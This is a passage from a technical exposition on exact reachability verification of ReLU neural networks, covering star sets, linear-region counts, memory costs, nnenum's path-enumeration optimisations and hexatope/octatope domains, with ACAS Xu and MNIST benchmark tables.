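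The published algorithm solves the LPs in step 2 once per incoming star and reuses the bounds after the star has split. This saves work but can produce empty stars. Suppose a layer contains two neurons with inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − ½, and the incoming set is the square from the running example. Both neurons are unstable on the square. But on the half where z₁ ≤ 0, z₃ is at most −½, so the second neuron is always off there. The algorithm still splits this half, and one of the two resulting stars is empty because its points would have to satisfy both x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ ½.

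An empty star contributes no points, so the result is still exact. But the pseudocode never removes it, so later neurons would keep splitting it. VeriVITAL's documentation recommends detecting empty branches early with an LP. The extra LP is worthwhile because, without any such test, a layer with k unstable neurons would turn one star into 2ᵏ stars.

The same procedure works for other piecewise linear activation functions. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small factor γ instead of replacing them with zero. Antal and colleagues handle it by setting the i-th diagonal entry of M to γ, rather than the 0 used for ReLU.

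### The running example with stars

In the network from the first section, the hidden neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is the sum of their ReLUs. The input square, written as a star, has

c = (0, 0), V = the 2 × 2 identity matrix, P: −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1.

The first layer's weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its biases are zero. After the affine map, c is still (0, 0), V equals the weight matrix, and P is unchanged. This star is the same diamond that the half-space method found.

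Row 1 of V gives z₁ = α₁ + α₂, which ranges over [−2, 2]. Row 2 gives z₂ = α₁ − α₂, with the same range, so both neurons are unstable.

The first neuron splits the star in two. One copy gains the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and keeps its matrix. The other gains α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, and the first row of its matrix becomes (0, 0). Both copies still have (1, −1) as their second row, so the second neuron splits each with the same pair of inequalities, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0. Where the second neuron is off, the second row becomes (0, 0). This gives four stars, all with centre (0, 0). Each star's predicate contains the limits of the square and that star's two inequalities from the table.

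| First, second neuron | Added to the predicate | Rows of V | Image in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | (1, 1), (1, −1) | triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| on, off | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (1, 1), (0, 0) | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
| off, on | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, −1) | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) |
| off, off | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (0, 0) | the point (0, 0) |

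The predicates describe the four triangles of the input square, which have equal areas. Their images are one triangle, two line segments, and a single point. The program needs no special treatment for the segments because it only replaces rows of a matrix with zeros.

The output layer adds the two coordinates, so it multiplies each V by the row (1, 1). The four products are (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), which give the outputs 2α₁, α₁ + α₂, α₁ − α₂ and 0. These are the formulas from the first section, with α in place of x.

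Suppose outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden. In the first star, the condition 2α₁ ≥ 1.5 becomes α₁ ≥ 0.75. With this constraint added to the predicate, the LP solver might return α = (1, 0). The input star has a zero centre and an identity matrix, so the corresponding input is also (1, 0), and its output is 2. If only outputs of 3 or more are forbidden, the first star would need α₁ ≥ 1.5, which contradicts α₁ ≤ 1. The other three stars cannot meet the condition either, so the network is safe.

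### Why the answer is exact

Let c₀ and V₀ be the centre and basis matrix of the input star, and let c and V be those of any star in the computation. For every α that satisfies that star's predicate, the input c₀ + V₀α produces the values c + Vα at the current point in the network. The argument relies on this property.

The union of the stars equals the reachable set at the start, and each operation preserves this equality. The affine map applies to c + Vα exactly what the layer applies to its input. At an unstable neuron, every allowed α gives xᵢ ≥ 0 or xᵢ ≤ 0, so it belongs to at least one of the two copies. The ReLU leaves the values unchanged in the first copy and acts as M in the second, so the two copies together cover every α and give each one the correct output. Since each neuron's ReLU changes only its own coordinate, the program can apply the ReLUs one at a time in any order and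 get the same set. By induction over the layers, the union of the final stars equals the network's reachable set.

Verification is therefore sound and complete. The program adds the inequalities of the unsafe set to each final predicate and checks whether a solution exists. If none of these combined systems has a solution, no input in the set leads to an unsafe output. Otherwise, any solution α gives a real counterexample, the input c₀ + V₀α. The procedure always ends, given enough time and memory, because each neuron at most doubles the number of stars.

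*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states the first section's union-of-polytopes result for the values of all neurons jointly, with one polyhedron for each activation pattern. Star methods describe each polyhedron in terms of the few variables α that determine all the other values.

### Processing stars in parallel

Each star can be processed independently because its bounds, cuts and images depend only on its own c, V and P. The program can therefore send each incoming star to a different processor core and collect the results at the end of the layer. Tran and colleagues do this with a parallel loop.

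They measured the speedup from using more cores on one ACAS Xu network with property 4 (property 3 in their own numbering). The check took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten, nearly the ideal tenfold gain. With 90 cores it took 31 seconds, about 25 times as fast as with one. Part of the shortfall must come from the first layer, which receives only one star, so one core does all the work while the others wait. Later layers receive more stars, but some stars take longer to process than others, and no core can start the next layer until every core has finished the current one.

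### Stars against polyhedra

The fairest comparison is with a method by the same group, because the two differ mainly in how they represent a set. *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Tran, Musau and colleagues, 2019) splits sets neuron by neuron in the same way but stores them as ordinary polyhedra, using the Multi-Parametric Toolbox for the affine maps and projections.

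They differ in one other step. After each split, the polyhedron method deletes the flattened half if it lies inside the other half. In the running example, this leaves only the triangle, because the two segments and the point all lie inside it. The output set remains exact, but the deletion discards the information about what happens to three quarters of the inputs. The star algorithm keeps all four pieces.

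Tran and colleagues ran both methods on 17 safe ACAS Xu cases, using 90 cores of a server with 384 gigabytes of memory. The polyhedron method reached its one-hour limit on seven of them. The star method finished all 17, taking between 6 and 77 seconds on 16 of them and about 25 minutes on the other, which was the only case of property 1.

The paper reports that stars were on average more than 70 times as fast as the polyhedron method. This figure treats six of the polyhedron method's timeouts as runs that finished in one hour, and it leaves out property 1. On the ten cases where both methods finished, stars were 36 to 80 times as fast, with an average of about 50. The average over all the cases could be far higher than 70, because it is unknown how long the unfinished runs would have taken.

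Faster hardware would not have closed the gap. The table lists the later results beside the polyhedron paper's timings for three of the same cases, which were run on a four-core desktop computer. The two numbers in each network's name identify the previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation.

| Network, property 4 | Polyhedra in the output set | Polyhedra, 4 cores | Polyhedra, 90 cores | Stars, 90 cores |
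|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,9 | 16 | 249 s | 233 s | 6.3 s |
| 5,7 | 34 | 523 s | 275 s | 7.7 s |
| 3,8 | 295 | 3,283 s | 770 s | 15.2 s |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the computers differ. Still, the extra cores barely sped up the check on the network with 16 polyhedra, which had too few pieces to use 90 cores. Changing the representation made the same check 37 times as fast.

Some of the gain may come from the software, since the polyhedron method relied on a general-purpose library and also had to run containment checks. But most of it follows from the algebra, because stars reduce both affine maps and projections to matrix multiplications. In both methods, computing the reachable set takes nearly all the time. For stars, it took 95 per cent of the total on average, and checking the result against the unsafe set took the rest.

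Stars reduce the work for each piece but not the number of pieces. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses the same toolbox, still describes the exact method as often infeasible for high-dimensional systems or very large networks.

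## How the number of sets grows and what it costs in memory

Whichever representation it uses, an exact method normally produces one set for each activation pattern that occurs in the input set, so its running time and memory use depend on the number of patterns.

### Upper bounds

N neurons can have at most 2ᴺ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. The true maximum is far lower because the network has only five inputs.

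In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off at a hyperplane in the input space. Counting the patterns therefore means counting the pieces into which n hyperplanes can divide a d-dimensional space, as Pascanu and colleagues (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, pointed out. Let r(n, d) be the largest possible number. The first n − 1 hyperplanes make at most r(n − 1, d) pieces. They also cut the last hyperplane, which has d − 1 dimensions, into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) parts, and each part splits one existing piece in two. Hence

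r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1), with r(0, d) = r(n, 0) = 1.

The solution is a sum of binomial coefficients,

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Two lines in the plane give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 pieces, the four triangles of the running example. Three lines give 7, so at least one of the eight on/off combinations never occurs. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2ⁿ and the formula brings no improvement.

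The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has n = 50 neurons and d = 5 inputs, which gives at most 2,369,936 pieces, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Within one piece, the values entering the next layer are affine functions of the five inputs, so each of that layer's 50 neurons cuts it along at most one hyperplane. Each later layer can therefore divide a piece into at most 2,369,936 smaller ones. Over six layers, the bound is 2,369,936⁶, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸.

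*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) proves a tighter bound. If only k neurons of a layer are on in some region, the layer's output has at most k dimensions there, which limits how many pieces the next layer can make. The improvement matters mainly for networks with a narrow layer. For a network with 784 inputs and two layers of 11 neurons, the bound falls from 2²² = 4,194,304 to 2,449,868. For ACAS Xu, it is still 1.8 × 10³⁸, because every layer is ten times as wide as the input.

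### How depth can multiply regions

Some networks do have enormous numbers of regions. Take a layer of two neurons that computes

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. The layer folds the interval in half, so two inputs reach the next layer as the same value, and any cut the next layer makes appears twice in the original interval. Applying t twice gives four linear pieces. Applying it ten times gives 1,024 pieces with 20 neurons, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons can make at most 21 pieces on a line.

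*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) uses folding in several dimensions to show that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. For a network the size of ACAS Xu, the construction folds each of the five input directions ten times in each of the first five layers. This produces 10²⁵ copies of the sixth layer's regions, or about 2.4 × 10³¹ regions in total. Any upper bound that depends only on the layer sizes must be at least this large, although a network needs carefully chosen weights to have this many regions. Those weights don't need high precision, since *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU Regression Neural Networks* (2025) gives a lower bound like the 2014 one for networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1.

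### Why trained networks have far fewer

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the average number of regions instead of the maximum. They proved that the expected number of regions per unit volume, in a network with random weights and biases, is at most

(TN)ᵈ/d!,

where T is a constant that depends on how the weights and biases are distributed. A further, informal argument suggests a total of about Nᵈ/d! over the whole input space. This is roughly the number for a single layer with the same N neurons, so on average depth adds almost nothing.

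A network produces many activation patterns only if a typical neuron switches on and off repeatedly as the network's input moves across the space. The neuron's pre-activation must then cross zero many times, which requires either very steep functions or closely coordinated weights, as in the folding construction. Both are rare with random weights, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that they are also hard to learn by ordinary training.

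The theorem covers trained networks only if its constant stays small during training. They did not prove this, but their experiments suggest it. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, the prediction for two dimensions, then dipped slightly and recovered over 20 passes through the data. It also stayed close to its starting value when the networks had to memorise random data, where extra regions would have been useful.

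More recent counts support the estimate. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, trained small networks to separate three clusters of points and enumerated every region. The table compares their averages for five inputs with the two formulas.

| Hidden layers of 16 neurons | Layer-by-layer upper bound | One layer with as many neurons | Regions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
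| 1 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 47 million | 242,825 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.9 million | 1.8 million |
| 4 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.3 million | 5.0 million |

With four layers, the upper bound is more than 400 million times too high, while the single-layer formula is off by a factor of less than two. For ACAS Xu, the corresponding estimate is 300⁵/5!, or about 20 billion regions over the whole input space, which is 28 orders of magnitude below the upper bound.

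These are estimates of an average, and there is probably no quick way to find the exact number for a given network. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. It is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which is thought to be harder than finding one.

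They also identified six definitions of a linear region in the literature, which can give different counts for the same network. One of their examples computes a function with three linear pieces but has seven activation patterns, two of which occur only on sets with no area. Activation patterns always give the highest count of the six, and an exact method has to go through them. A method that splits at every unstable neuron cannot detect in advance that two neighbouring pieces will end up with the same formula.

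### Numbers of sets in practice

The table below lists the number of sets or paths that exact methods found in actual verification problems. The first count is from Tran and colleagues, the next three are from Bak and colleagues, and the last four are from *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, which used networks that combine a controller with a model of the system it controls, unrolled over time.

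| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Input set | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 2,8 | 5 | 300 | property 4 (3 in the paper's numbering) | 421 |
| ACAS Xu 3,3 | 5 | 300 | property 9 | 338,600 |
| ACAS Xu 4,2 | 5 | 300 | property 2 | 484,555 |
| ACAS Xu 1,9 | 5 | 300 | property 7 | hundreds of millions, incomplete |
| Controller, 9 layers | 3 | 1,427 | benchmark range | 25,312 |
| Controller, 14 layers | 3 | 2,292 | benchmark range | 25,312 |
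| Controller, 19 layers | 3 | 3,057 | benchmark range | 462,833 |
| Controller, 24 layers | 3 | 3,822 | benchmark range | 236,062 |

All four ACAS Xu networks have the same architecture, so much of the difference in their counts must come from the input set. Property 4 covers a small box, while property 7 covers the entire input range. The count for property 7 is incomplete because the search stopped at the first violation. Hanin and Rolnick's bound is proportional to volume for boxes above a certain size, so halving every side of a five-dimensional box in that range would divide the bound by 32. This is why a verifier may finish quickly on a small neighbourhood of one encounter but never finish on the full input range.

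The number of inputs matters even more, because it is the exponent in Nᵈ/d!. With 300 neurons, the estimate is 45,000 regions for two inputs, 20 billion for five and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Gaines and Bi ran into this growth when they tried to enumerate the regions of a network with eight inputs and 128 neurons, trained to predict California house prices. They stopped after 8 million regions, far short of the nearly 2 trillion that the formula predicts.

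By contrast, a large network can have few sets if most of its neurons are stable. The 14-layer controller network has 865 more ReLUs than the 9-layer one but the same number of sets, and the largest network in the table has about half as many sets as the next largest. If k neurons are unstable on the input set, there are at most 2ᵏ patterns, however many neurons the network has. The first case, with 421 stars, must therefore have at least 9 unstable neurons, and property 9, with 338,600 paths, must have at least 19.

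Discarding impossible patterns early saves time because so few patterns can occur. Böing, Howar and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, found that inputs could trigger only about 1 per cent of the patterns in their tests. On a network with 19 ReLUs, a program that listed all 524,288 patterns before testing them had not finished after five days. Testing after each layer and extending only the patterns that were still possible took five hours.

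One can also change the network itself. Removing the ReLU from a neuron that is always on over the input set, or deleting a neuron that is always off, does not change the outputs for that set. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) goes further by deliberately reducing the number of regions. It cites earlier evidence that many regions of trained networks are redundant because nearby regions have similar affine functions. However, merging similar regions changes the network's function, so a proof about the reduced network does not automatically apply to the original.

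### Memory for ACAS Xu

At the output of an ACAS Xu network, a star's predicate has at most 310 inequalities in five variables. Each inequality consists of five coefficients and a right-hand side, and each number normally takes 8 bytes. The predicate therefore takes up to

310 × 6 × 8 = 14,880 bytes.

The centre and basis matrix add only 30 numbers, or 240 bytes, for a total of about 15 kilobytes per star. The 338,600 stars of property 9 would take about 5 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop's memory. At the same size, every 100 million stars for property 7 would take 1.5 terabytes.

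This is a worst case, because only unstable neurons add inequalities. Splitting forms a binary tree, and a binary tree with 338,600 leaves has an average depth of at least 18.4, so the stars contain an average of at least about 18 cuts each. The total for property 9 is therefore roughly between 0.5 and 5 gigabytes.

Many of these inequalities are redundant. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all choices of weights, the regions of a ReLU network with d inputs have at most 2d faces on average, regardless of width and depth. For five inputs, the average is at most 10, so most inequalities in a long predicate usually don't affect the shape of the set. Deleting the redundant ones would save memory, but testing each inequality requires solving an LP.

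Memory use also depends on the order of the computation. A program that finishes each layer before starting the next must hold all of that layer's sets at once. Parallel processing can increase memory use further. The face-lattice program was written in Python, whose standard multiprocessing package copied the main program's memory to every new process, once per layer. The program reduced this overhead by computing the first few layers without parallel processing, then starting the parallel processes only once, while there were still few sets to copy.

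If the user only needs to know whether a property holds, the program can discard each finished set after checking it, and depth-first search keeps the list of unfinished sets short. Stargalla and colleagues showed that, under three of their six definitions, counting regions takes polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time. A user who wants the whole reachable set still has to store every piece, unless a hybrid zonotope uses binary variables to represent all the pieces as one set.

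### Running out of memory on images

Tran and colleagues tested exact stars on five networks that classify MNIST digits. They took one image of the digit 1, allowed every pixel to change by up to δ, and looked for the largest δ at which they could prove that the network's classification stayed the same. The over-approximation in the table also uses stars, but it keeps a single star per layer instead of splitting it.

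| Hidden layers | Neurons | Largest δ proved, over-approximation | Largest δ proved, exact stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0048 | 0.0058, then out of memory |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0101 | none within 1 hour |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0089 | none within 1 hour |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | none within 1 hour |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | none within 1 hour |

On the smallest network, the exact method proved a δ about 20 per cent larger than the over-approximation did. Above δ = 0.0058 it produced too many stars to store, so the true limit may be higher. This network has fewer than half as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network, but it has 784 inputs instead of 5. Because it has more inputs than neurons, the binomial formula does not reduce the upper bound below 2¹⁴⁰, or about 10⁴².

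Each star is also much larger, because its predicate has 784 variables and at least 1,568 inequalities, a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. Stored as a full table of numbers, the predicate takes about 10 megabytes, nearly 700 times as much as the largest ACAS Xu star. A server with 384 gigabytes of memory, like the one Tran and colleagues used for ACAS Xu, could hold fewer than 40,000 such stars, and 16 unstable neurons can produce 65,536. Storing the pixel limits separately, as two numbers per pixel, would bring each predicate below 1 megabyte, but three or four more unstable neurons could produce enough extra stars to use up the space saved.

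Bak and colleagues later ran their faster program on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs, and it succeeded when the perturbation was small enough. But they concluded that path enumeration is the wrong approach for such networks because the number of paths soon becomes too large, and they recommended over-approximation with refinement instead.

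## Exact path enumeration in nnenum

The layer-by-layer star algorithm holds all the pieces of a layer in memory at once and solves up to two LPs per neuron for every star. nnenum (the Neural Network Enumeration Tool), an open-source Python program by Stanley Bak, computes the same exact pieces in a different order with far fewer LPs. Bak and colleagues developed its exact mode in 2020. Another mode over-approximates some neurons instead of splitting at them, and it benefits from the same optimisations, according to Bak's documentation.

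### The waiting list and the step function

nnenum keeps a waiting list of partly processed stars. Each entry consists of a star, the layer it has reached and the next neuron in that layer. At the start, the only entry is the input set. The program repeatedly removes one entry and passes it to a function named step, which moves the star past one neuron:

1. If the star has just finished a layer, step applies the weights and biases of the next one. If no layers are left, it checks whether the star overlaps the unsafe set and reports the result.
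2. It finds out which signs the input to the next neuron can take on the star.
3. It applies the neuron's ReLU as the layer-by-layer algorithm does. This leaves one star if the neuron is stable and two if it is not.
4. It puts the resulting star or stars back on the list, marked with the following neuron.

The program stops and reports "unsafe" as soon as a finished star overlaps the unsafe set. If the list empties first, the network is safe.

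The loop always ends because each star put back on the list has one fewer neuron left to process than the star it came from, and each neuron at most doubles the number of stars.

Each finished star corresponds to a different path. When a star splits, the neuron is on in one half and off in the other, and all stars later produced from a half keep that neuron's state. Any two finished stars therefore differ at least at the neuron where they separated. Every feasible path is also included, because each point of a star belongs to at least one of its halves.

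This procedure never creates the empty stars that can arise in Tran and colleagues' published algorithm, because `step` tests each star just before splitting it and splits it only if both signs occur in it. On property 9, nnenum and Tran and colleagues' toolbox both counted 338,600 paths, which is a good check on both programs.

### What each change contributed

Bak and colleagues started with a plain version and added one change at a time. They ran every version on the 180 ACAS Xu cases of properties 1 to 4, with a limit of ten minutes per case. They used a laptop with a six-core Intel Xeon E-2176M processor and 32 gigabytes of memory. Each row of the table keeps the changes above it, except that the two ways of shrinking the box are alternatives. The last row uses the formula.

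| Version | Cases solved (of 180) | Property 3, network 1,1 (safe) | Property 1, network 1,1 (safe) | Property 2, network 4,5 (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 90 | 561 s | over 600 s | over 600 s |
| Depth-first search | 124 | 526 s | over 600 s | 470 s |
| Bounds instead of copies | 131 | 232 s | 399 s | 239 s |
| Stored point | 147 | 116 s | 166 s | 97 s |
| Zonotope | 147 | 80 s | 159 s | 94 s |
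| Bounds for a whole layer at once | 152 | 58 s | 129 s | 71 s |
| Zonotope's box shrunk by LPs | 157 | 103 s | 65 s | 34 s |
| Zonotope's box shrunk by a formula | 166 | 58 s | 50 s | 27 s |
| 12 threads | 180 | 12 s | 10 s | 2 s |

For a safe network, every version visits the same paths. The drop from 561 to 58 seconds in the third column therefore comes entirely from doing less work per path.

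The size of each gain depends on the order in which the changes are added. For example, the row that adds the zonotope shows no additional solved cases, but both methods of shrinking the box need the zonotope. The measurements cover only networks with five inputs, and Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted their choices to this benchmark.

### Depth-first search and memory

The program can take stars off the waiting list in any order. Breadth-first search always takes the star that has made the least progress, so all the stars move through the network roughly together, as in the layer-by-layer algorithm. Depth-first search takes the star that has made the most progress, so the program follows one path to the output before it returns to the others. Both orders produce the same set of finished stars, so the choice does not affect exactness.

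All 34 cases that depth-first search added are violations of property 2. Depth-first search can stop at the first unsafe output, which may lie on one of the first paths it follows. Breadth-first search must propagate nearly every star through all six hidden layers before it reaches any output. On safe networks, where the program must visit every path, the two orders take about the same time.

Depth-first search also needs much less memory. When a star splits, the program continues with one half and leaves the other on the list. At the end of a path, it picks up the half it left there most recently. The list therefore never holds more than one star for each split on the current path.

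In the two-neuron example, the first neuron splits the square into two triangles, one of which goes on the waiting list. The second neuron splits the other triangle, and one of the resulting pieces also goes on the list. Two stars then wait while the program carries a third star through to the output. Breadth-first search would produce all four stars before it checked any of them.

The difference is small here, but it grows with the number of paths. An ACAS Xu path has at most 300 splits, so the waiting list needs about 5 megabytes at worst. Breadth-first search may have to hold nearly all the stars of property 9 at once, which takes at least a hundred times as much memory.

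This saving is possible because `step` does not put a finished star back on the list. The program returns a verdict, and a counterexample if there is one, but not the reachable set. To keep the whole set, it would have to save every finished star and continue after finding a violation.

### Testing signs with fewer LPs

The plain version tests a neuron's sign by copying the star twice. It adds "input ≥ 0" to one copy and "input ≤ 0" to the other, then uses an LP solver to check whether each copy still contains a point. In *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak (2020) reports that unnecessary copying took up most of the running time at first.

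The next version leaves the star unchanged and uses Tran and colleagues' two LPs to find the minimum and maximum of the neuron's input. The result is the same, because the input can be zero or less somewhere on the star exactly when its minimum is at most zero. Tran and colleagues had not measured how much this helps. The change more than halved the time for property 3 on network 1,1.

LP solving then took the largest share of the runtime. But the sign test only requires knowing whether the bounds lie on opposite sides of zero, not their exact values. nnenum therefore stores one concrete point with each star and updates it along with the star, so it always has an actual value for the neuron's input. If this value is positive, the maximum must be positive too, so the program solves just one LP to find the minimum. If the minimum is at least zero, the neuron is always on. If it is negative,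 the star has to split. If the stored value is negative, the program computes only the maximum. It needs both LPs only if the stored value is exactly zero.

After a split, the stored point belongs to one half. The other half gets the point where the LP reached its minimum or maximum, which lies on the opposite side of zero, so no further search is needed. Solving one LP instead of two cut the time for property 3 on network 1,1 from 232 to 116 seconds.

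Many sign tests need no LP at all, because an estimate from the ranges of the variables αⱼ settles them, as in Tran and colleagues' toolbox. Alongside each star (c, V, P), nnenum keeps a box, with limits lⱼ ≤ αⱼ ≤ uⱼ, that contains every α allowed by the predicate P. The box, together with the star's own centre and basis matrix, defines a zonotope that contains the star. On this zonotope, the largest input to neuron i is

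cᵢ + max(Vᵢ₁l₁, Vᵢ₁u₁) + … + max(Vᵢₘlₘ, Vᵢₘuₘ),

and the smallest is the same sum with min in place of max. For ACAS Xu, each sum has only five terms besides the centre. If zero lies strictly between the two values, the program goes back to the stored point and an LP. The zonotope can save time but cannot change the result, and it adds only ten numbers to each ACAS Xu star.

A box usually does not remain a box when a neuron's hyperplane cuts it. The simplest solution is to add the cut to the star and leave the box unchanged. The zonotope still contains the star, but after many cuts it may be much larger than the star, and then its range for a neuron nearly always includes zero. This explains the uneven results in the table. Using the zonotope reduced the time for property 3 on network 1,1 by almost a third, but it barely helped with the larger input box of property 1. On network 1,3, it increased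 the time for property 1 from 485 to 496 seconds.

nnenum also saves work by testing all the neurons of a layer as soon as a star enters it. A neuron that is stable on a star is also stable on every part of that star, so one early test is enough for all the parts. The plain version tests each neuron only when it reaches that neuron, so if three earlier neurons have split the star into eight, it tests the same stable neuron eight times. With early testing, the program repeats the test after each split only for the later neurons that previously had both signs. This adds some tests for neurons that turn out to be unstable and takes some memory for the bounds, so the gain was modest, with five more cases solved.

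### Shrinking the zonotope's box

Shrinking the zonotope's box after each cut would make the zonotope more useful. Bak and colleagues tried two ways to do this. Both keep every allowed α inside the box, so the sign tests remain correct.

The more accurate method solves two LPs for each variable to find its smallest and largest values under the whole predicate. These bounds form the smallest box that contains all allowed values of α. A star with five variables needs ten LPs.

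The simpler one uses a formula that considers only the old box and the new inequality w₁α₁ + … + wₘαₘ ≤ g. The program first finds the corner of the box where the left-hand side is smallest. Call that smallest value s. If it exceeds g, the new set is empty. Otherwise, each variable can use up at most the remaining slack, g − s. If wⱼ is positive, the upper limit on αⱼ becomes the smaller of uⱼ and

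lⱼ + (g − s)/wⱼ.

If wⱼ is negative, the lower limit rises in the same way, and if it is zero, the limits don't change.

For example, suppose a neuron cuts the square −1 ≤ α₁, α₂ ≤ 1 with the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1. The left-hand side is smallest at the corner (−1, −1), where it equals −2, so the slack is 1. This lowers both upper limits from 1 to 0, so the new box has a quarter of the old area.

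The formula misses a bound in the two-neuron example. The bottom triangle of the square satisfies α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0. Each inequality alone leaves a slack of 2, the full width of the square, so neither shrinks the box. Together they imply α₂ ≤ 0, which the LP method finds because it uses both inequalities at once.

The formula nevertheless solved 166 cases and the LP method only 157. The zonotope is meant to avoid LPs, but the LP method solves ten of them for each new star. For property 3 on network 1,1, the LP method nearly doubled the running time, from 58 to 103 seconds, while the formula left it unchanged. For property 1, both methods helped a great deal because the zonotope without shrinking had become too loose to be of much use, but the formula was still faster. Bak and colleagues expect both methods, especially the LP method, to slow down as the number of inputs grows.

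### Parallel workers

nnenum can also process stars in parallel. Each thread has its own waiting list and runs the algorithm on it. The threads regularly share the lengths of their lists, and if one runs out of work, the others move some of their stars to a common queue. This changes only the order in which the program visits the paths.

Unlike in Tran and colleagues' parallel program, no core has to wait for the others at the end of a layer. Bak and colleagues measured the speedup on property 2 and network 4,2, which has 484,555 paths. One thread on the laptop took 655 seconds, and a rented server with 48 physical cores took about 15 seconds. Part of this 44-fold speedup comes from the server's faster hardware, but on both machines, doubling the number of cores roughly halved the time until all physical cores were in use. With all cores in use, the program still spent about 90 per cent of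 its time in the step function rather than on coordination.

The 14 cases that only the parallel version solved all belong to property 1. The slowest took 408 seconds, so all 180 finished within the limit.

On unsafe networks, the speedup from parallel search depends partly on luck. For property 2 on network 4,5, twelve threads cut the time from 27 seconds to 2, although the laptop has only six cores. The threads search different parts of the tree, and one of them may find a violation early. On network 3,6, however, the parallel version was slower, taking 5 seconds instead of 2.

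### Hexatopes and octatopes

After these changes, most of the running time still goes into LPs that bound the inputs to neurons. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues argue in *The Octatope Abstract Domain for Verification of Neural Networks* that faster exact computation matters even for tools that start with over-approximations. The more often such a tool splits to refine its result, the closer its running time gets to that of exact enumeration.

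*The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* (Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) tests two kinds of set that fit around a star more closely than a zonotope does. Both are stars with a restricted predicate. In a hexatope, each inequality limits the difference between two variables, αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b. An octatope also allows sums, giving inequalities of the form ±αᵢ ± αⱼ ≤ b. Both can include limits on single variables, as a box does. Every hexatope is therefore an octatope, though one sentence in the paper mistakenly states the reverse.

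The restriction turns each LP into a network-flow problem, for which specialised algorithms exist. Suppose the program wants to maximise w₁α₁ + … + wₘαₘ subject to inequalities αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ bᵢⱼ. Every LP has a dual, a second LP with the same optimal value. Here the dual asks for amounts fᵢⱼ ≥ 0 that minimise the sum of all bᵢⱼfᵢⱼ, subject to the condition

(sum of fᵢⱼ over j) − (sum of fⱼᵢ over j) = wᵢ for every i.

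This describes the transport of goods. Each variable is a place, fᵢⱼ is the amount shipped from place i to place j, bᵢⱼ is the price per unit on that route, and wᵢ is the net amount that place i must send out. An extra place, which represents a variable fixed at zero, balances the total and accounts for limits on single variables.

For an octatope, the program first replaces each αᵢ with two variables, pᵢ for αᵢ and qᵢ for −αᵢ. The inequality αᵢ + αⱼ ≤ b then becomes two difference constraints, pᵢ − qⱼ ≤ b and pⱼ − qᵢ ≤ b, which roughly doubles the size of the flow problem.

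The theoretical advantage is that some flow algorithms are strongly polynomial. Their number of steps is at most polynomial in the number of places and routes, however large the prices and amounts are. No algorithm with this guarantee was known for general LPs.

Neither kind of set can represent every cut exactly, so the program uses both as it uses the zonotope, for quick tests alongside the star, and the final result remains exact. After each cut, the program has to shrink the set to fit the star again. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues used LPs for this step with all three kinds of set. They counted the LPs in seven ACAS Xu cases, and the table gives their results for property 3 on network 1,6.

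| Set kept beside the star | LPs to bound neurons | LPs to shrink the set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotope, not shrunk | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotope, shrunk | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

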